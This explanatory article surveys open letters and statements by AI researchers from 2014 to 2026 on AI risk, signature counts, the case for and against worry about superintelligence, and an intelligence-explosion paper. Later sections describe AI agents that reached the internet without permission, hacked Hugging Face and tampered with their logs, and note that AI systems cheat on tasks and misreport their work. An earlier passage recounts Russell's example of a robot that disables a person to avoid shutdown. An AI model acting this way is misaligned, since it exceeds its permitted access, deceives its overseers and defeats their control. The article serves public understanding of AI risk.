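# Open letters and public statements by AI researchers on research priorities, risk and the AI race

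## What are these statements, and who writes and signs them?

An open letter is a public text that people endorse by adding their names. Since 2014, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed many of them, along with physicists, economists, executives and a few actors. The letters concern the aims of AI research, the technology's possible benefits and harms, and how competition between developers affects safety. Their requests range from more research to an outright prohibition, and their length from a single sentence to a letter with a twelve-page appendix. A signature shows that a person supports the text, but not that they accept every argument that organisers, journalists or other signatories later make on its behalf. People who disagree sharply about AI have often signed the same letter.

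### Terms that recur

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all of it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, uses slightly stronger wording and refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Neither term has an agreed test, so people who sign the same letter may have quite different systems in mind.

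Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train current systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a system can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. An intelligence explosion would be very fast growth in capability driven by that loop. Some writers define recursive self-improvement more strictly. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, uses the term only for the point at which companies hand AI development over to AI entirely. By that definition, a company can automate much of its research without reaching recursive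 self-improvement.

A frontier company develops the most capable current AI systems, called frontier models. In 2026 the frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most lists also include Meta and xAI. People sort AI risks by when they arrive. Near-term risks come from AI in use now or soon. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* gives the example of hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants because of bias in its training data. Long-term risks come from future systems more capable than people.

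### How the form decides who can sign

The earliest of these texts is a newspaper article from spring 2014, in which the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged readers to take superintelligent machines seriously. It was not open for signature. Because only four people had to agree on the wording, they could argue at whatever length the editor allowed, but the article shows the support of only those four.

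The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a four-paragraph letter with a detailed research agenda attached. Signatories could endorse the general aim without vouching for each item in the agenda. Tegmark circulated the letter partly to find common ground between researchers who saw superintelligence as a threat to human existence and researchers, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning their field.

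Anyone who signs a set of principles has more to agree to, because they must accept the whole list. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has five headings, from human control to company accountability. Its endorsers include both individuals and organisations, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

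A one-sentence statement gives signatories almost nothing to object to. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories state that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority", as with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because he expected it to draw a broader consensus than a longer letter. The organisers also wanted to create common knowledge, so that a researcher who worried in private would learn that prominent colleagues worried too, and that everyone else now knew it.

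DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence doesn't specify what the risks are, how to reduce them or who should do so. That allowed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that build such systems, to sign alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects such systems to kill everyone by default. Yudkowsky told Fast Company "That's a tent large enough to include me," because the sentence sounds true whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or nearly hopeless.

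Two months earlier a much longer letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Because it made a concrete request, none of those three chief executives signed it, and neither did Yudkowsky, who thought it asked for too little.

Some earlier signatories also did not sign a September 2025 call for international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI to be prohibited everywhere. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, noted the absence of Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, and of Altman and Amodei, who had signed the single sentence. Jackson also noted that this call, unlike the earlier texts, asked for binding rules. These comparisons are loose, since the organisers, the dates and presumably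 the invitations differed each time, but the pattern is what one would expect if each added demand gives somebody a reason to decline.

Executives may still sign a statement that makes a request if the drafters word it carefully. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, that is, for holding capability gains to a rate that safety work can keep up with. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Willison (2026) also listed Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company.

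In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributed this breadth to a few choices by the drafters. They asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the full danger. He endorsed the text, though he would have gone further. The list carries weight because of the signatories' job titles, but everyone who added a comment did so in a personal capacity.

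Companies sometimes sign documents in their own names. Six did so in September 2026, when they accepted four voluntary commitments described in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Unlike an open letter, such an accord is a pledge about the signatories' own conduct.

### The organisers

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, has organised more of these texts than anyone else. Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. Hawking and Musk, the best-known signatories of its 2015 research letter, sat on its scientific advisory board at the time.

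The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in San Francisco that does research, campaigns and helps build the field of AI safety. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the 2023 statement to the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings, begun in 2023, at which senior scientists from China and Western countries agree on joint statements. In Beijing in 2024, they called for bans on, among other things, AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* that several of the Chinese participants later signed the 2025 call for red lines.

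Employees of AI companies are the newest organisers, and several one-off coalitions also formed in 2026. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives issued a warning about the economy, which the law firm CMS (2026) summarised for its clients. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries wrote about AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In November, just before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) covered a statement against only that company.

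### The main statements, 2014 to 2026

The table lists more than 350 signatories for the one-sentence statement, which is the number at its release as reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

| Date | Statement | Organiser | Request | Signatures and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Newspaper article on superintelligent machines | The four authors | Take the risks of superintelligence seriously | 4 authors, no sign-up |
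| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | Research how to make AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 on 6 September 2026 |
| July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | More than 1,000 in July 2015 |
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute | Pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 on 3 August 2026 |
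| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | More than 350 on 30 May 2023 (Roose) |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Set red lines for dangerous AI behaviour | Meeting participants, no running count |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety and partners | Agree international red lines by end of 2026 | More than 200 on 22 September 2025 (Transformer) |
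| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until safe and publicly supported | 71,390 on 26 July 2026 |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Future of Life Institute | Keep people in charge of AI | More than 1 million in September 2026 |
| July 2026 | We Must Act Now | Economists and AI researchers | Prepare now for AI's economic effects | Over 200 in July 2026 (CMS) |
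| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of AI companies | Develop tools for pacing automated AI research | 1,324 on 2 August 2026 (Willison) |
| October 2026 | Letter on containing cyber-capable AI | Group of scientists | Create an international body to oversee containment | About 400 on 13 October 2026 (CNA) |
| November 2026 | The MisAnthropic Statement | One-off coalition | Reject Anthropic's safety claims and bid for power | At least 80 on 18 November 2026 (The National) |

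### What a signature count can show

Signature counts keep growing, so a count means little without a date. The pause letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*) and now has nearly thirty times as many. The superintelligence statement had about 15,000 on 22 October 2025 and more than 50,000 a week later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Its present total includes 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through its own petition.

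The dates of the letters need checking. The research letter's web page is now dated 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January of that year in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

Anyone can sign most of the large open letters. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* reported of one in 2015 that "Anyone can sign the letter." The Future of Life Institute (2016) describes two levels of checking. Every published name goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. The label "verified" goes only to people whom staff have contacted directly or who have said publicly that they signed. An email check proves only that somebody controls the address, not that the named person signed.

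In its first days, the pause letter's list of signatories included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, though neither had signed. The organisers of the superintelligence statement rely on signatories to rate one another's authenticity and prominence. The most prominent names rise to the top of the list, so most visitors see the least typical signatories.

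Anonymous signatures also pose a difficulty, because outsiders have to trust the organisers about who signed. Of the 1,134 people on the employees' statement on its first day, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity presumably brings in people who fear trouble at work.

The biggest gap in these figures is the number of people who read a letter and declined to sign, which no organiser publishes. Because signatories select themselves, a total shows only the minimum support for a letter and cannot be turned into a percentage. The 1,324 employees of August 2026 are a lot of people to say such a thing about their own industry. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from the office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, soon cited "more than 1,300".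 But without knowing how many colleagues saw the text and declined, nobody can tell whether the signatories speak for most of the staff or for a worried minority.

A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 sentence and the October 2026 letter, while LeCun signed neither. He has given his reasons publicly, arguing that recent security incidents reflect engineering failures and not a threat to human existence. Most people missing from a list have given no explanation. They may have refused, never received an invitation, or meant to sign but never did.

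An opinion poll avoids part of this problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask. The Future of Life Institute published one alongside its superintelligence statement, in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. The poll is better evidence of American public opinion than 71,390 signatures, though it comes from an organisation with a stake in the answer. It does not measure what AI researchers think.

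The totals from different letters also can't be added together to count signatories, because some people signed more than one. Bengio, for example, signed the pause letter, the one-sentence statement, the call for red lines, the superintelligence statement, the Pro-Human declaration and the scientists' letter of October 2026.

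## How did signatories first argue for taking long-term AI risk seriously?

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published their 2014 article in HuffPost in April and in The Independent in May. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas, and they worried that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction. The Independent's version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, has only seven short paragraphs. But the article is one of the few places to look for the reasoning, because many later statements, including the single sentence published in 2023, contain no argument.

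### The argument, step by step

The authors relied on five premises:

1. Everything that civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence. If AI magnifies that intelligence, the benefits could be huge, and might include an end to war, disease and poverty.
2. No physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
3. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, so the transition might be explosive.
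4. People might not be able to control such machines.
5. Few people are doing serious research on any of this.

They concluded that everyone should ask what to do now to improve the chances of getting the benefits and avoiding the risks. That's a modest conclusion. The authors gave no date for superhuman AI and no probability of disaster, and they didn't ask anyone to stop building anything. (They also mentioned jobs, autonomous weapons and an "IT arms race" behind recent progress, but the long-term argument doesn't depend on those.)

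The premise that civilisation is a product of intelligence explains both why AI could be so useful and why losing control of it would be so serious. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) illustrates the second point with chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people but survive only because people allow it. The premise slightly overstates the role of intelligence, though, because civilisation also took hands, fuel and several thousand years of trial and error, which a machine wouldn't get just by thinking well.

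The physical premise is the safest of the five. A brain is an arrangement of matter, and nobody has given a good reason why it should be the best possible arrangement for thinking. But this shows only that superhuman AI is possible in principle, not that anyone will build it. The claim that there are "no fundamental limits" to what can be achieved is also overstated, because physics does limit computation. The argument requires only that those limits lie well above the human level.

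The conclusion doesn't strictly depend on machines improving themselves. Machines that took fifty years to overtake people might still be hard to control. A sudden transition would make the problem more urgent, because people would have less time to notice and correct their mistakes.

The article's discussion of control is its least developed part. The authors imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand, and they wrote that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They didn't explain why a machine capable of these things would do them against its builders' wishes.

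*Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* named four non-profit institutes as exceptions to the lack of research: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute. CSER's notice of the article lists three of its authors, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, as advisers to the centre, and Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes printed under the article in The Independent don't mention these ties. Readers would have wanted to know about them, although they don't make the claim about the lack of research false.

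### The message from the aliens

In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued that people were doing too little to prepare for AI. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we probably wouldn't just tell it to call when it gets here and say we'll leave the lights on. Yet they thought this was more or less how people were treating AI.

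The comparison with an alien arrival works well against the excuse that AI risk is decades away. Anyone who would start preparing today for aliens due in several decades can't ignore AI risk for that reason alone.

The alien analogy proves much less about AI itself. We would know from the message that the aliens exist, that they are superior and roughly when they will land, whereas in 2014 people disputed all of this about superhuman AI. The aliens would also have their own purposes, while developers have at least some say in what an AI system pursues. Finally, people can decide not to build a machine, though they couldn't stop the aliens from coming. This is a reason to fear AI less than aliens, but also to think that acting early might achieve something.

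The comparison also depends on there being something useful to do in the meantime. It isn't obvious what that would be when all we know about the aliens is that they are coming. Critics soon raised the same problem about AI.

### How likely does the risk have to be?

People have read the article as claiming either that a catastrophe is likely, or that a catastrophe is uncertain but would be so bad that research on preventing it is worth funding now. The article's wording ("might", "possible", "potentially") commits it only to the second, weaker claim.

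Some supposed sceptics also agreed that long-term AI risk deserved some work. Journalists often quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research as a voice of restraint, but he had said in an interview that even a small chance of the feared scenarios justified investing time and effort. Scott Alexander cited that interview in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He concluded that sceptics and believers both mostly wanted a few bright people to work on the early stages of the problem, without bans or panic.

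To illustrate the weaker claim, suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 8 billion people, and that a $100 million research programme started now would prevent one in a hundred of those disasters. The programme would then save 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 = 800,000 lives on average, at $125 each, which is cheaper per life saved than almost anything a health service buys.

So even someone pessimistic about the research and optimistic about AI could favour the programme. But these numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the same programme saves 80 lives on average, at a cost of $1.25 million each. If the research prevents nothing, perhaps because it concerns machines quite unlike the ones people eventually build, it saves nobody, however likely disaster is. It could even do harm by helping developers build dangerous systems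 sooner. And the benefit of early work is only what it adds to the work people would do later anyway, once the danger was plain.

Another problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that when the loss is this large, even a tiny probability that nobody can check can seem to justify almost any expense. So anyone who uses the argument needs an independent reason to think the probability isn't tiny.

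In 2014 the main evidence came from surveys. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people at most professions this century, but thought it very hard to predict when. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe reported that, in a survey of the 100 most-cited researchers, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of such machines on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. That 15% can't be used directly in the calculation above, because it includes outcomes that are merely bad on balance, and because expertise in building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting its effects. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a consensus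 that the risk was one in a million.

### Where the ideas came from

Alan Turing made most of this argument in the early 1950s. He thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon surpass people, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also considered turning off the power at strategic moments, though he had little confidence in it.

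The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good left it implicit that the process can repeat.

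Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine could be better than the last while the improvements keep shrinking. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the improvements go on forever but never add up to more than two units. An explosion requires each generation to speed up the work by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Good gave no argument that this would happen, and whether it would is an empirical question.

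*Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published later in 2014, gave the missing account of why a machine might act against its makers. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. A highly capable system could therefore be very good at pursuing a goal that its makers had specified badly. Bostrom stated that none of this depended on a breakthrough being close.

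### Objections from AI researchers

#### Andrew Ng: it's too early to do anything useful

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in an early 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars: it might become a real problem in a few hundred years, but nobody could do productive work on it yet. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had already processed more text than any person could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

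When Ng repeated the Mars remark a year later, he also said that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

Russell answered by comparing long-term AI risk to an asteroid. If astronomers saw a large one on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows in advance how long a solution will take. He also disagreed with Ng's Mars comparison. People were already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, so Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

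The asteroid example shows that some distant problems can't wait, but it doesn't fully answer Ng's other point, that he had no idea what to work on. Astronomers know how asteroids move and could start designing a way to deflect one tomorrow, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a superhuman AI system would look like inside. In the calculation above, Ng was disputing how much early research would help, so he could have accepted a fairly high probability of disaster and still declined to work on it. His view of the timing now looks badly wrong. He spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but within twelve years AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research.

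#### Yann LeCun: machines have no drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were social primates who used intelligence to gain dominance. They wrote that intelligence alone doesn't create the urge to dominate. Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

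That last step is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Russell replied that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct, because survival is useful for nearly any goal it might have. In an online exchange about the article, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If there is any chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

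LeCun answered that only remarkably stupid engineers would build such a robot without safeguards. He said engineers would write limits into its objective and add new ones when something went wrong, much as people do with laws. They could also build a second machine solely to stop the first.

The coffee robot example shows that a badly specified goal can produce dangerous behaviour without malice, but not that real developers will specify goals that badly, which is the central disagreement. LeCun expected engineers to find and fix faults as they go, as they have with most technologies. Russell doubted that they could rely on a second try with a system more capable than themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks added that a machine clever enough to subvert society would surely understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might, but that understanding that something troubles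 people is different from having a goal that takes it into account.

#### Oren Etzioni: the experts aren't worried

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted data. In March 2016 the AI researchers' association AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asking when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the answers of the 80 who replied:

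| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the result under a subtitle stating that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Dafoe and Russell replied that the survey had not asked about a threat. Someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and be very worried about it, and Russell himself was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". They added that Etzioni could as easily have written the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than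 a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

Etzioni apologised for having quoted a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by his data and the need for data. He was right that surveys are better evidence than anecdotes like the Rutherford story. For every Rutherford, several experts may have correctly called something impossible, but nobody retells their stories. However, Etzioni asked the fellows only when they expected superintelligence, not whether it would be dangerous. The survey's first ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, so the fellows were right about that period. Six of them expected it in the period that has just begun.

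### The argument again, in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a much longer version of the case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if AI takes over AI research and development. The authors include Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Like the 2014 article, the paper has no page where others can add their names.

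#### What AI already does

Chan and colleagues could draw on company records, whereas Good had only a thought experiment. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems can finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. If the recent trend continues, they will handle tasks that take experts several months by mid-2028.

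These figures come largely from the companies themselves, and Clark helped write the Anthropic report that gives the figure for code. More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. The authors acknowledge that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that systems with good benchmark scores don't always make people more productive. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, some observers see such evidence as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more like the spreadsheet, a better tool for work that people still direct.

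#### Will the loop speed up or fade?

The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while making new chips requires factories and takes years. It estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a human researcher's day of work. At that rate, the computers could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million after a generous allowance for error. By comparison, frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI has reached expert level and costs no more to run than today's systems.

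To find out whether the loop accelerates, they borrowed an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E rises in step with A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it's smaller, progress fades. An explosion therefore needs the ratio r = λ/β to be above 1, a condition that Good left out.

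Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the best available estimates of r from historical data, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

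However, r is very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three areas are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three the data are compatible with progress that fades. If λ were below β by the same margin, each doubling would take 1.31 times as long as the last and there would be no explosion. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, which would make the true r lower. But the estimate also leaves out most improvements that developers make after the main training run, which suggests a higher true r.

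The 17 months also assume that nothing else gets in the way, and the authors list several things that might:

- **Computing power.** If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, a software-only explosion isn't possible. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. AI can learn from its own attempts where it can check the results quickly, as in coding. In biology, tests are slower and cost more.
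- **Tasks that resist automation.** Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere gives runaway growth within six years. But that model includes hardware and an economy that pays for more research, and two of its four authors also worked on the September paper, so it isn't independent support for a software-only explosion.
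- **Time.** A frontier training run can take three months or more.

Training time seems the hardest of these to reconcile with the headline number. By the ninth doubling in the paper's own calculation, software quality doubles in about two weeks. No company could train a new frontier model from scratch that fast, so the gains would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs. The paper mentions both, and says it's unclear how far either can go.

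They claim only that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, and that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one. Press coverage was less careful. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but reported further down that the authors consider it far from certain.

Some of the authors go further when they write alone. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) says he reluctantly believes that people now live in the time when AI research will become fully automated. Lermen (2026) reports that Clark gave this a 60% chance by the end of 2028, and that Pachocki predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Both men work for companies trying to build such a system, so they know things that outsiders don't but also have reasons to believe in the project.

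#### What could go wrong, and what the authors want

The paper is more specific about danger than the 2014 article. Threats might speed up more than defences. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. A state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. And as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance and the skill to spot what is going wrong.

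A real case could support the argument about control. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then they tried to tamper with records of their actions. Nobody had given them a drive to dominate, but they broke rules while pursuing a narrow task, which is closer to Russell's coffee robot than to the placid machines that LeCun and Zador described. LeCun can fairly answer that people noticed, investigated and can now fix the faults, and that the incident doesn't show agents seeking power or resisting shutdown.

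Where the 2014 authors asked "all of us" to think, Chan and colleagues address governments and make three groups of requests:

1. **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems improve and how they divide spending between people and computing. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at US nuclear plants.
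2. **Be able to steer it.** Governments would develop safety conditions for continued development, ways to pause particular research workloads, and methods for checking that others comply with any future agreement. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, includes a "speed limit" on capability growth. Some automated research would take place only on networks cut off from the internet.
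3. **Prepare for the effects.** Governments would write emergency plans, fund defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and make sure that courts, legislatures and citizens have AI tools good enough to catch unlawful uses of AI by the state.

The authors don't ask for an immediate pause, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. The reporting request looks the easiest to defend, because estimating r properly requires figures that only the companies hold, and those figures would help both people who expect an explosion and people who think the idea is wrong.

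### Which premises can people now check?

Nobody seriously disputed that human intelligence built civilisation. The claim that machines can out-compute brains has changed the most from a philosophical argument to an observation, because AI systems now beat human experts at some research tasks, including an AI safety problem for which they found better solutions than people had. Their superiority at practically everything is still a forecast.

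If the companies' figures are right, AI already does a large share of the work on its successors. But nobody has yet observed that work speeding itself up without more computing power or more people, and the argument for an intelligence explosion still rests on estimates of r.

The Hugging Face incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of current systems. They regained control in that case, but no experiment on weaker systems can fully establish whether they could regain it from a system more capable than they are. Turing raised this question when he discussed the power switch.

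The complaint about neglect is now the most dated. In 2014 the authors could name only four small institutes. For the 2026 incidents alone, Chan and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two independent research groups.

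## What research did the 2015 open letter ask for?

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015 came with a list of research to do. Russell and Tegmark helped write the list, less than a year after complaining that hardly anyone was researching long-term AI risk. Much of it is unrelated to superintelligence, including research on wages, software bugs and lawsuits over traffic accidents. It also covers machines that might resist being switched off.

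### The Puerto Rico conference

The letter came out of *The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges*, a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Participants arrived on the evening of 2 January and left after lunch on the 5th, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organising committee included Russell, Tegmark, Horvitz, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought a year earlier. Tallinn, the institute and CSER provided money and organisational help.

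About 70 people came, among them economists, lawyers, philosophers, Google's general counsel and Elon Musk. The organisers invited no reporters, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), attributed the timing to recent progress in areas such as speech and image recognition, which had made some effects on society that once seemed distant look pressing.

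After a morning of introductory talks, the programme had four three-hour sessions, two of them on AI at or above the human level. One session was about the economy and one about law and ethics. Another covered how and when people might create human-level AI, and the last, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom and Musk among the speakers.

The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015). It became public on 11 January, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. A day later, AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter.

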